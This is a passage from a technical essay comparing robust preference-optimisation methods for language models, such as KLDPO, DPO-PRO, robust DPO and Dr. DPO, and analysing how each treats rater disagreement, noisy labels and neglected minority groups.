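is smallest, which is at s = 0.76. Ordinary training gives the same answer. The penalty can move the model towards a tie only indirectly, by making the reward function flatter.

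The approximation is also justified only for small shifts away from the data, because the result behind it assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It gives no guarantee for a population with different tastes. In training, Xu and colleagues dropped the square root from the penalty and used the squared gradient itself, which is an upper bound only when the average squared gradient exceeds 1.

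### Tests without raters

Xu and colleagues present both methods as protection against shifts in human preferences, but no human supplied the preferences in their experiments. In the first experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, to classify emotions in text, and used its scores for anger and fear as rewards. The training labels came from a mixture of the two that favoured fear, and the evaluation gradually shifted the mixture towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse further from it, while KLDPO and WDPO remained stable. In the second experiment, the labels came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 qualities such as honesty and verbosity. Models were trained on a blend of two qualities and tested on five measures, three of them absent from training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

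These are real shifts in the objective, but they don't resemble a change in the population of raters. Each training set came from a single reward function, equivalent to one rater with mixed tastes, so there was no neglected group whose records KLDPO could have given more weight. The results suggest that both methods make a model less specialised in its training objective, which could help a minority, but they don't show whether reweighting real records would pick out the right people.

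The third experiment tested general ability. For each prompt in HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues generated ten answers and paired the one that ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They then tested the trained models on six standard benchmarks. The scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
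| Varied hard tasks (BBH) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The gains in mathematics and instruction following are large, but multistep reasoning became clearly worse. Most of that loss came from problems that involve tracking where objects are, where the score fell from 0.40 to 0.26 at both temperatures, and assigning people to teams, where it fell from 0.35 to 0.24 at the lower temperature. Among the smaller models, WDPO lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 0.08 to 0.06, and KLDPO lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's science and multistep reasoning scores by one to three points out of 100. The comparison does not include the models' scores before preference training, but DPO's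 mathematics score of 0.03 is so low that KLDPO may have avoided damage more than it added skill.

The temperatures in these runs were also very low. At τ = 0.005, a difference in loss of 0.01 multiplies a record's weight by 7.4. On a pair with 76% support for A, a flexible model trained to the optimum would learn s = 0.501. Even with Xu and colleagues' β of 0.01, which greatly amplifies small leads, the odds of A against B would rise by a factor of only about 1.8 relative to the reference model. With settings like these, the model stays close to the reference model where raters disagree.

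### How the radius should change with more data

More data should allow a smaller radius, but how much smaller depends on what the developer thinks is wrong with the sample. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in their robust models' parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At the slower rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many records instead of four. Sahu and Wells proved that KLDPO and WDPO can also reach n^(−1/2), provided the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n² for KL sets and 1/n for Wasserstein sets.

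Sahu and Wells acknowledge that getting this speed can mean leaving the true distribution out of the ambiguity set. The distance between a sample and the distribution it came from shrinks only as fast as 1/n in KL divergence, and usually much more slowly in Wasserstein distance for complex data. If the radius shrinks faster than this distance, the set soon excludes the true distribution, and training behaves as if there were no ambiguity set. A radius large enough to keep the true distribution inside brings the rate back to about n^(−1/4). Sahu and Wells confirmed this trade-off in a simulation with 15 groups, in which they varied only the radius.

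Even the slower schedule only covers the risk that the developer asked too few people from the right population. With 100 independent labels on the example pair, a KL radius of about 0.019 nats contains the true rate 95% of the time, and training against the worst case gives s = 0.67. With 10,000 labels, the radius falls to 0.0002 nats and s rises to 0.75. But Group N's preferences remain 0.70 nats away however many labels the developer collects. A developer who worries about recruiting the wrong mixture of people needs a radius that does not shrink with n, and has to choose it from knowledge about the population, because they can't tell who is missing from the number of records.

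The error in these theorems is also the distance between the model trained on a sample and the model that the same robust objective would select with unlimited data. A fast rate means that training approaches that robust model quickly as the sample grows, whether or not raters or the people they represent would prefer it.

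## What changes when only the labels may move?

An ambiguity set around whole records lets the adversary change which questions count as well as what raters think of the answers. DPO-PRO lets only the label probabilities vary. Kim and colleagues based the method on their argument that only judgments stay uncertain as data accumulate. They add that many developers now refresh prompts and answers during training, and that the language models that often replace raters make their own errors.

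More data can remove only some of the uncertainty about labels. With enough labels on a pair, we can learn what share of the rater pool chooses A, but not how often those raters make mistakes or how the pool differs from the people who will use the model. This supports a radius that stays fixed as data accumulate, to cover these lasting errors rather than sampling error.

### The worst case for one pair

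Let q be the estimated share of raters who prefer A, and p the share that the adversary chooses instead. DPO-PRO measures the distance between them by the chi-squared divergence, which for two outcomes is

(p − q)²/q + (p − q)²/(1 − q) = (p − q)² / [q(1 − q)].

If this is at most ρ, then p can range from q − √(ρq(1 − q)) to q + √(ρq(1 − q)), cut off at 0 and 1. The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst case is the lower end of this range if the model leans towards A and the upper end if it leans towards B.

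On the example pair, where q is 0.76, a radius ρ of 0.1 lets q move by 0.135. The worst case is then 0.625, and a flexible model learns that value. That would be the true rate if group N made up 39% of the population instead of 20%. The worst case reaches 0.5 when ρ is 0.26²/0.1824, or about 0.37, and at any larger radius the model learns a tie. Developers can calculate all this exactly with almost no compute, whereas KLDPO and WDPO rely on approximations.

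The same loss can be written as ordinary DPO plus a penalty. For the logistic loss, the difference between the loss on a label for B and the loss on a label for A is simply h, the model's reward gap in favour of A. Apart from the cut-off at 0 and 1, the DPO-PRO loss on a pair is therefore

DPO loss + √(ρq(1 − q)) · |h|.

The penalty discourages confidence in either direction and is strongest where raters are most divided. The table shows its size at ρ = 0.1.

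| Share for A (q) | Penalty per unit of reward gap | Learned probability s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.157 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.151 | 0.50 |
| 0.76 | 0.135 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 0.96 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

At this radius, every pair with support for A between about 35% and 65% becomes a tie.

Keeping prompts fixed can prevent the kind of reversal KLDPO produced in the example with 9,200 records. There, 200 records about long answers with sources pushed the model towards shorter answers, although 76% of the labels on length alone favoured longer ones. If the developer knows the label shares for each kind of comparison, DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 stops at exactly 0.5. The adversary can't give the 200 records extra weight, and it can't change their labels because they are unanimous.

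### Which raters fit this set?

The set is a poor description of raters who slip at random. If every rater has the same flip rate ε, slips move the recorded share by ε|1 − 2q|, where q is now the true share. This shift is zero when raters are evenly split and largest when they are unanimous, the reverse of the pattern in the table. DPO-PRO also moves in the wrong direction. When ε is below one half, slips pull the recorded share towards a tie, so the true share is further from a tie than the recorded share, but DPO-PRO moves closer to a tie.

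A small sample of reliable raters fits better. The standard deviation of a single label is √(q(1 − q)), and with n independent labels the standard error of the estimated share is √(q(1 − q)/n). A radius of ρ = 0.1 therefore gives roughly the 95% confidence interval from 38 raters. This is awkward for the argument behind DPO-PRO, because sampling error is the only part of the uncertainty that more labels remove. A developer can still keep ρ fixed to allow for a lasting difference between raters and users, but that difference need not vanish when the raters agree.

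### One label per pair

DPO-PRO needs an estimate of q, and many datasets have only one label for each pair. If that label favours A, the estimate is 1, so q(1 − q) is zero and the set contains only the recorded label, whatever the radius. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their loss then becomes ordinary DPO and treats binary labels as ground truth. The method is therefore least cautious when the developer has asked only one person about a pair, even though people in the repeated-judgment study made the same choice only 68% of the time.

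A few more labels help less than one might expect. Three raters drawn at random for the example pair would all agree 45% of the time, and the set would then collapse. If they split two to one for A, the estimated share is 0.67 and the worst case at ρ = 0.1 is 0.52. The same population can therefore produce complete confidence or near-indifference, depending on which three people the developer asks.

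Kim and colleagues suggest other sources for q, such as having a language model judge the same pair several times or converting a reward model's scores into probabilities. But these methods measure a model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how much people disagree. If a judge gives the same biased answer ten times, the estimate is 1 and there is no allowance for error. Reward models are also poor at identifying divisive pairs, so the radius may be smallest for the pairs where the developer needs it to be largest.

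Another remedy is label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε and a label of 0 with ε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the worst case for a model that agrees with the label is

0.9 − √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.805.

Smoothing by 0.195 from the start would have had the same effect. The set is no longer empty, but it is the same size for every pair, so it assumes that ratings of a question about where executives studied are no more reliable than ratings of one about a reactor's safety systems, though the raters in PluriHarms were far less consistent about the reactor.

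### Tests with switched preferences

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons. They describe the labels as human, although the title of the paper that introduced the dataset includes the phrase "scaled AI feedback". Either way, the "true" preferences in the experiment came from a reward model, Eurus 7B. They reversed these preferences at a flip rate of 0%, 30% or 60% and trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on the result. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the trained model's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset. DrDPO, one of the methods compared, uses a KL set over whole records, as KLDPO does.

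| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Win rate, 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DrDPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO did better than the alternatives only at a 60% flip rate, where most preferences were reversed. At that rate every recorded share lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the formula turns all such pairs into ties when the radius ρ is 0.1, so a flexible model trained to the optimum would learn nothing from the labels. Learning nothing helps when most labels are reversed, but it is hard to imagine a population of raters who are wrong more often than right. At a 30% flip rate, the same radius erases every preference the reward model was less than 88% sure of, and DPO-PRO fell behind.

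The average reward-model scores show the same pattern under noise. At 30% flips, DPO scored 729 and DrDPO 754, while DPO-PRO scored 656 to 713. At 60%, DPO-PRO led with 447 to 500, while DPO scored 400 and DrDPO 419. Kim and colleagues first wrote that DPO-PRO was ahead on such measures at every noise level. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) later reported the same scores in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* and acknowledged that DPO-PRO was slightly behind at 30%.

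Both papers also apply the method to a maternal health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit. Health workers can call only 210 of 2,100 mothers each week, and a language model turns instructions such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" into a formula for choosing whom to call. GPT-4o-mini compared 9,500 pairs of formulas ten times each to produce the training data. The resulting q measures how consistently one model judges a pair, not whether health workers would disagree about it.

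In the first version of this experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO's win rate was 35% without added noise, compared with DPO's 55%. With 30% of the labels flipped, it rose to 64%, while DPO's fell to 45%. It would be strange for worse labels to cause such a large improvement. The later version used Phi-3-mini and scored the resulting call schedules with human-designed formulas. DPO-PRO beat DPO at all four radii, for example by 5,678 to 5,465 at ρ = 0.1 without added noise. But DPO-PRO's scores again rose when the researchers added noise, as did DPO's, and the judged win rates were mixed. Kim and colleagues found no simple relation between the radius and performance. They suggest that the original labels were already very noisy and that extra noise kept the models from fitting accidental patterns.

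Given a request to favour midday calls to women who had registered through an NGO, the DPO model produced a formula that included both the 10:30–12:30 and 12:30–3:00 slots. The formula from DPO-PRO, the more cautious method, included only the later slot. Whether this narrower reading is safer depends on what the health worker meant by "midday".

### Separate radii for groups, prompts and labels

DPO-PRO does not protect against a population that changes its questions as well as its opinions. Jian and Yang address this in TPO with separate radii. The group radius lets the adversary change the mixture of groups, as in group DRO. The prompt radius lets it slightly shift a prompt's numerical representation while the answers stay the same, and the label radius lets it flip up to a fraction ρ of the probability on each label.

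Because TPO counts flips directly, its label set survives when there is only one label per pair. If M is the model's reward gap in favour of the recorded answer, the worst-case loss is

−log σ(M) + ρ · max(M, 0).

For ρ below one half, this is smallest at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which corresponds to a preference probability of 1 − ρ. A radius of 0.1 therefore caps a model's confidence at 0.9, and a radius of one half or more produces a tie. The target is the same for every pair in a group, however much its members would have disagreed about that pair, so TPO avoids the collapse by making its caution independent of disagreement.

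The cap has a different effect when many single labels concern the same comparison. Suppose a flexible model that leans towards A is trained on separate records, 76% labelled A and 24% labelled B. The adversary flips a tenth of the labels for A and leaves those for B alone, because they already disagree with the model. The model then learns a probability of 0.76 × 0.9, or about 0.68, for A, and reaches a tie at a radius of 0.34.

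TPO also allows a different label radius for each group. A developer could use this to treat one group of raters as less reliable, but the model would then learn weaker preferences from that group.

Jian and Yang call their ambiguity set rectangular, meaning the adversary can choose its changes independently. It can pick the worst label probability for every pair, then the worst prompts, then the worst mixture of groups. DPO-PRO is also rectangular across pairs. Independence makes the calculation easy, but it allows combinations that no population of raters could produce.

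On a second pair, group M might choose A with probability 0.7 and group N always, which again gives a pooled rate of 0.76. If group N grew from 20% to 39% of the population, support for A would fall to 0.625 on the first pair but rise to 0.82 on the second. No mixture of the two groups could bring the second pair below 0.70, yet DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 allows support to fall to 0.625 on both pairs at once. Kim and colleagues call their method significantly less conservative than sets around whole records. That is true for rare prompts, but the method can be more conservative about labels because each pair gets its own full radius instead of sharing one with the other pairs.

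Separate radii help only if the developer can tell which kind of change to expect, and Jian and Yang's experiments suggest that this is difficult. They used short social-media texts, with preferences from a reward model that mixed scores for anger and fear. A clustering algorithm divided the records into six groups, so the groups represent similar texts rather than similar people. In one test, the weight on anger rose from 0.2 in training to 0.8. The label radius should cover this change, but on its own it raised the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 82.9% to 83.3%. The prompt radius alone gave 85.0%, and all three radii together gave 85.4%. The researchers had also chosen the radii on validation data with the same groups, prompts and preferences as the training data, so the validation data could not show how far any of these would move.

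### A shared limit on errors

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, limit the errors jointly. They drop the Bradley–Terry assumption and work with a table of preference probabilities for all pairs of answers to a prompt. Such a table can contain cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The aim is a model whose answers no competing model can reliably beat, even if the adversary changes the table. All pairs within a prompt share one limit:

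Σ KL(p for the pair, q for the pair) ≤ ρ.

Under this limit, raters can be badly wrong about a few pairs or slightly wrong about many. Suppose three pairs each have 76% support for one answer. Turning one pair into a tie uses 0.158 nats, so a radius of 0.2 allows one tie but not two. Spreading the radius evenly lowers support on all three to about 59%. The limit is more plausible than assuming the worst for every pair, but it restricts only the size of the errors, so the changed labels still need not fit any real group's tastes. Each prompt also has its own limit, so a change on one prompt doesn't reduce the change allowed on the next. The method requires every q to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out single labels without smoothing.

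Ahmed and colleagues focused mainly on preferences that rest on slim majorities. They constructed 60 games with three answers in a cycle, where one majority was only 1.5 to 4 percentage points above an even split and the other two were 25 to 40 points above it. Reversing the slim majority takes a shift of at most about 0.003 nats. On all 60 games, a model trained for a radius of 0.2 had a better worst case at that radius than a standard method. But a more cautious model, trained for 0.4, did worse than the standard method on every game when the actual radius was 0.05.

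A second experiment is closer to the question of neglected raters. The researchers invented three groups who liked detailed, concise or balanced film reviews, trained on their average preferences, and tested the model on other mixtures of the groups. The robust model beat the standard one under at least 77% of the mixtures at every combination of radii. The smallest training radius did best, even when the mixture changed greatly. The tests varied the groups' shares, while training allowed for changes to individual pairs, and a small allowance for those changes was enough.

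### Disagreement at the moment of choosing

A developer can also leave the model as it is and apply the ambiguity set when selecting an answer. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generate several candidate answers, collect satisfaction scores for each, and choose the answer with the best worst-case average. Their main rule uses a KL penalty, but they also analyse a chi-squared set, for which the worst-case average is

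mean − √ρ × standard deviation,

provided the radius is small enough that no rater's weight would become negative. If each rater simply approves or disapproves, the mean is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), and this is the DPO-PRO formula again.

The consequences differ because there are other answers to choose from. Suppose every rater gives one answer a 7, while 80% give another a 9 and the rest give it a 3. The divisive answer has the higher mean, 7.8, but a standard deviation of 2.4. The uniform answer wins once ρ exceeds 0.11, which means assuming that dissatisfied people make up more than a third of users instead of a fifth. When raters disagree, DPO-PRO moves toward having no preference, whereas DARC favors an answer that fewer people dislike. DARC still can't distinguish a neglected group's low scores from those of careless raters.

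Zou and colleagues give two reasons for the same penalty. The first is that too few people may have rated each answer. In that case, the radius should be about log(K/δ)/n, where K is the number of candidates, n the number of raters, and δ the accepted chance of error, so it shrinks as n grows. The second is that satisfaction may really differ between users. More ratings do not remove that difference, so the radius should not shrink as n grows.

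DARC is also the only one of these methods with results from human raters. One variant picks the least divisive answer among those with nearly the best worst-case value. On MT-Bench, it raised the average human score from 7.56 to 8.08 compared with choosing by the mean, and the spread between raters fell from 0.67 to 0.55. The gain was 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed least and 1.04 on the fifth where they disagreed most. The higher average is surprising, since the rule gives up some of the estimated mean for agreement. It rose possibly because answers with a high but unstable estimate had often scored well by luck.

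Collecting several ratings for every candidate is too expensive for everyday use, so Zou and colleagues propose rewriting an answer in slightly different styles and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after accounting for average reward and length. It identified 64 of the 100 prompts on which people disagreed most. The reward model wasn't especially sensitive to wording on the other 36, so the measure gives the developer little reason to be cautious on prompts like these.

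## What kinds of mistake do noise-corrected losses assume?

Random mistakes move the recorded share of labels towards a tie, and worst-case training over labels moves the model further the same way. Noise-corrected losses move the model away from a tie. A developer who uses one specifies how raters make mistakes, then trains on an estimate of their real preferences. This at least makes the assumption about raters explicit, but if that assumption is wrong, the correction removes genuine preferences along with the mistakes.

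### A known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every recorded label reverses the true preference with the same probability ε, whoever the rater and whatever the pair. If L(recorded) is the DPO loss on the label as recorded and L(reversed) is the loss on the opposite label, the robust DPO loss is

[(1 − ε) · L(recorded) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

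Suppose the true label is A. The record shows A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the expected loss is

[(1 − ε)² L(A) − ε(1 − ε) L(B) + ε(1 − ε) L(B) − ε² L(A)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(A).

The terms for B cancel, leaving the ordinary DPO loss on the true label. If p is the recorded share for A, a flexible model therefore learns

s = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

This is the earlier equation for uniform slips, solved for the true share. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their loss that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which has the same effect as setting ε to 0.05.

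An older heuristic, conservative DPO, uses a plus sign between the two losses and omits the division, which amounts to label smoothing. A flexible model then learns (1 − 2ε)p + ε, which is closer to a tie than the recorded share. Two developers who agree that 10% of labels are wrong can therefore move the model in opposite directions if they use different methods. The table compares the two methods on the example pair, where p is 0.76. Its fourth column shows what share of the population would have to belong to group N for robust DPO's value to equal the true preference rate.

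| Assumed flip rate ε | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Matching share of group N | Records needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 16% | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.825 | 11% | 1.6 |
| 0.175 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0% | 2.4 |
| 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.00 | Impossible | 3.7 |

At ε = 0.24, robust DPO is exactly right if everyone prefers A and chooses the other answer by mistake 24% of the time. If the population instead consists of groups M and N, the same correction already removes all of group N's influence at ε = 0.175, and at higher rates it makes the model's preference stronger than group M's own. The last column follows from the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues proved, which grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε).

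For a pair of responses A and B, robust DPO's loss has no minimum if the assumed flip rate ε exceeds the share of labels for B, because it keeps falling as the model becomes more certain that A is better. If each pair has only one label, this happens at any positive flip rate, so a flexible model would become certain of every label, including the wrong ones. Robust DPO can correct mistakes only when similar pairs share parameters, so that the labels on one pair limit how certain the model becomes about another.

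The method also needs a value for ε, which Chowdhury and colleagues choose by cross-validation. Any flip rate from 0 to 0.24 fits the labels on the example pair equally well. Comparing many pairs helps a little, because uniform slips limit how much people can agree. At a flip rate of 0.1, neither answer in any pair should get more than 90% support in a large sample. But a 10% minority with the opposite taste on every pair would produce the same limit.

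Repeated judgments are better evidence of the flip rate. In the population of groups M and N, raters would repeat their choice on the example pair 79% of the time, which implies a flip rate of about 0.12. With that rate, robust DPO would give 0.84 for A. If we count all the inconsistency within each group as slips, the true share for A is 0.80, so the correction is slightly too strong, but group N keeps most of its influence.

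### Letting the majority decide

A developer can avoid estimating ε by changing the shape of the loss. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K,

where z is the reward gap in favour of the recorded answer and K is a constant. With a flip rate of ε, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

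Flips shrink the loss and add a constant, but as long as ε is below one half, the model with the lowest loss stays the same. The logistic loss in DPO does not have this property. One loss that does is the sigmoid loss, which equals the probability the model gives to the answer the rater rejected. On the example pair its expected value is

0.76(1 − s) + 0.24s = 0.76 − 0.52s,

which is smallest at s = 1. A pair with 51% support for A would also end at 1. The loss recovers which answer the majority prefers, but not how large the majority is.

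Nishimori and colleagues proved that ranking answers correctly is enough to improve on the reference model. Their proof assumes that one answer has a higher true reward than another exactly when more than half of clean labels favour it. This makes the minority wrong by definition, however consistent its members are.

Their analysis also allows the flip rate to depend on whether the first or second answer is truly better, provided both rates are below one half. They motivate this with a rater who favours GPT-4's answers over those of an older model regardless of quality. A rater who always did so would flip every label on pairs where the older model's answer was better. Their guarantee does not cover this flip rate of 1.

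### Rare outliers and improbable labels

Other methods assume that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give record i its own shift δᵢ and set the chance of its recorded label to

σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) + δᵢ).

A large positive shift explains a label that contradicts the reward. Their method, R3M, adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| to the loss on each record, so most shifts stay at zero. The best shift has a simple formula:

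δᵢ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)], 0}.

Substituting it back shows that the method caps each record's pull, the rate at which its loss falls as the reward gap moves towards its label. In ordinary training the pull of a label is one minus its predicted probability, and in R3M it is never more than λ. On the example pair, the labels for B reach the cap first, and for any λ below 0.76 the model learns

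s = 1 − (0.24/0.76)λ.

That is 0.84 at λ = 0.5 and 0.97 at λ = 0.1.

R3M recovers the true reward if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, if 1,000 of the first 10,000 labels are wrong (10%) and outliers grow with the square root of the sample size, a million labels may contain only 10,000 wrong ones (1%). This is an odd assumption about raters, because hiring more of them does not make them less careless.

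The guarantee also fails to show a benefit from R3M. The theorem sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss that averages over n records, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formulas above. At that level, any shift raises the penalty by more than it lowers the rest of the loss, so every estimated shift is zero and the bound describes ordinary training on corrupted data.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) allows a fixed share of flipped labels but assumes that a model of the clean data would give each of them a probability close to zero. This is called the tail contamination assumption. The paper's method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each record's influence on training by the predicted probability of its label raised to a power γ. With the default of γ = 2, a label that the model considers 1% likely keeps one ten-thousandth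 of its influence. People probably make more mistakes on evenly matched pairs than on obvious ones, but a mistake on an evenly matched pair has a probability of 0.5, which violates the assumption.

The formula they use for training has a property that they do not mention. At γ = 2, if t is the predicted probability of the recorded label, the loss is

−3t² + 2t³.

This expression and the one for the opposite label, which replaces t with 1 − t, always sum to −1. Hölder-DPO's default loss is therefore symmetric, and a flexible model learns 1 on the example pair.

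Fujisawa and colleagues used the method to estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH are wrong. Such estimates depend on γ. In a test where they had flipped 40% of the labels themselves, the method's estimate ranged from 24% at γ = 2 to 44% at γ = 8. Among the records that the method removed from Anthropic HH, they found many harmful requests for which both answers gave information that a model should have withheld. Raters had to choose between two bad answers, and they could reasonably disagree about which was worse. Removing the records raised the win rate of every method tested, as judged by GPT-4. This shows that the records hurt performance by GPT-4's standards, but not that the raters had misjudged them.

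### A reliability weight for each record

The newest of these methods lets reliability vary from one comparison to the next. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each record a weight w between 0 and 1 and set the chance of its recorded label to

w · P(label) + (1 − w) · P(opposite label).

RW-DPO gives each label a weight. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. The method starts from an ordinary DPO model and then alternates between updating the weights and the model. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 for any label that the model agrees with or only mildly contradicts. The method therefore assumes that the first model is roughly right and that strong disagreement with it is a sign of error. If group N's labels contradict the model strongly enough, RW-DPO can turn them into votes for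 A.

Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method can learn from one label per pair. Suppose that someone knew the true reward gap d and had to say whether a single label was flipped, with both possibilities equally likely in advance. They would be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|),

which is 24% on the example pair. To find every flipped label among 20,000, the gaps would need to be about log 20,000, or 9.9, which means support of 99.995% for the better answer. Few questions about taste are that lopsided.

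In simulations with random flips, the average error in the estimated reward, relative to the size of the true reward, was 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for robust DPO and 0.38 for RW-DPO. But the angle between the estimated and true rewards was nearly the same for all three, at 0.383, 0.383 and 0.378, compared with 0.150 when training on clean labels. The corrections mostly restored the strength of the preferences and did little to correct the relative weights of the features. When flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle was larger for all three methods, at 0.57 to 0.59.

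Luo and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 comparisons. The table shows how often a reward model rated the language model's answers higher than those produced after DPO training without added flips. They gave conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
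| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO beat ordinary DPO and conservative DPO did worse, as the formulas predict when flips are random. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels and also of 11–13% of the others, yet its win rate was highest when the labels were worst. Some of its advantage probably comes from something other than finding mistakes. The experiment had no neglected group, so it could not show how RW-DPO affects one.

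### Should a surprising label count for more or for less?

When the model gives a recorded label a low probability, KLDPO increases the record's weight because it may represent people who are underrepresented in the sample. The outlier-robust methods R3M, Hölder-DPO and RW-DPO instead reduce the record's influence because the rater may have been wrong.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, appear to be on both sides. They derive their method, Dr. DPO, from DRO with a KL set and describe it as optimising against the worst case. But the quantity they maximise over the set is

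h = log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

the log-likelihood of the label, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The distribution that maximises h is the most favourable one in the set. The resulting training loss is

−β′ log E[exp(h/β′)],

and it gives each record a weight proportional to exp(h/β′), which is larger for labels the model already expects.

A toy example from Wu and colleagues confirms this. A correct record has a log-likelihood of h = −0.1 and a flipped one has h = −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, Dr. DPO gives them weights of about 2 and 0, for a total of −0.2, compared with −1.1 when they count equally. Wu and colleagues say that the new weights are a worst-case distribution, but these weights raise the total log-likelihood and so lower the loss. The worst case would put all the weight on the flipped record, for a total of −2.0.

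To see the effect on the example pair, write τ for β′, which plays the same role as KLDPO's temperature. Training settles where

s/(1 − s) = (0.76/0.24) · [s/(1 − s)]^(1/τ).

If L is the log-odds of s, then L = log(0.76/0.24) + L/τ, so for τ above 1

L = [τ/(τ − 1)] · log(0.76/0.24).

Where KLDPO shrinks the log-odds by τ/(τ + 1), Dr. DPO stretches them.

| Temperature τ | KLDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
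| Infinite (ordinary DPO) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

At τ = 2, the model is already more certain than group M. At τ = 1, the default Wu and colleagues recommend, a flexible model ignores every label for B. Below 1, the outcome depends on where training starts, and a model that initially favours B strongly enough can end up certain of B.

Dr. DPO is therefore a method for mistaken raters. Wu and colleagues tested it by flipping labels in Anthropic HH at random and measuring how often the model preferred the answer that the test label favoured. With no added flips, accuracy was 63.6% for DPO and 66.2% for Dr. DPO; with 40% flipped, it was 55.2% and 58.8%. They take the improvement without added flips as a sign that the original labels contain errors. But accuracy on test labels is higher when a model matches the majority, so it would probably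 not fall much if the model lost a minority's preferences. This direction of weighting may also explain why DrDPO (Kim and colleagues' name for the same method) had a lower win rate than DPO only at a 60% flip rate, where the majority view that it strengthens is wrong.

### Earlier attempts to do both

The conflict appeared before DRO was used in preference learning. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that DRO did worse than ordinary training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and that its accuracy jumped up and down during training. To test whether outliers were responsible, they trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 records with the highest loss, doing this five times in total. DRO became accurate and stable on the remaining 4,049 of 5,049 records. They then flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned data, which hurt ordinary training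 slightly and DRO badly.

The second step is good evidence that wrong labels harm DRO. The first is more ambiguous, because nobody checked whether the 1,000 removed records were wrong. Some could have belonged to people whose circumstances the model did not capture, and DRO is supposed to help those people.

DORO, Zhai and colleagues' remedy, drops a fixed share of the highest-loss records in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. On COMPAS, accuracy for the worst-off of four demographic groups was 68.8% with ordinary training, 68.2% with one form of DRO and 69.1% with the corresponding form of DORO. The gains were larger on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, at 53.9%, 66.4% and 72.2% respectively. However, the researchers used group tags to choose the settings and the final models, which a developer without those tags could not do.

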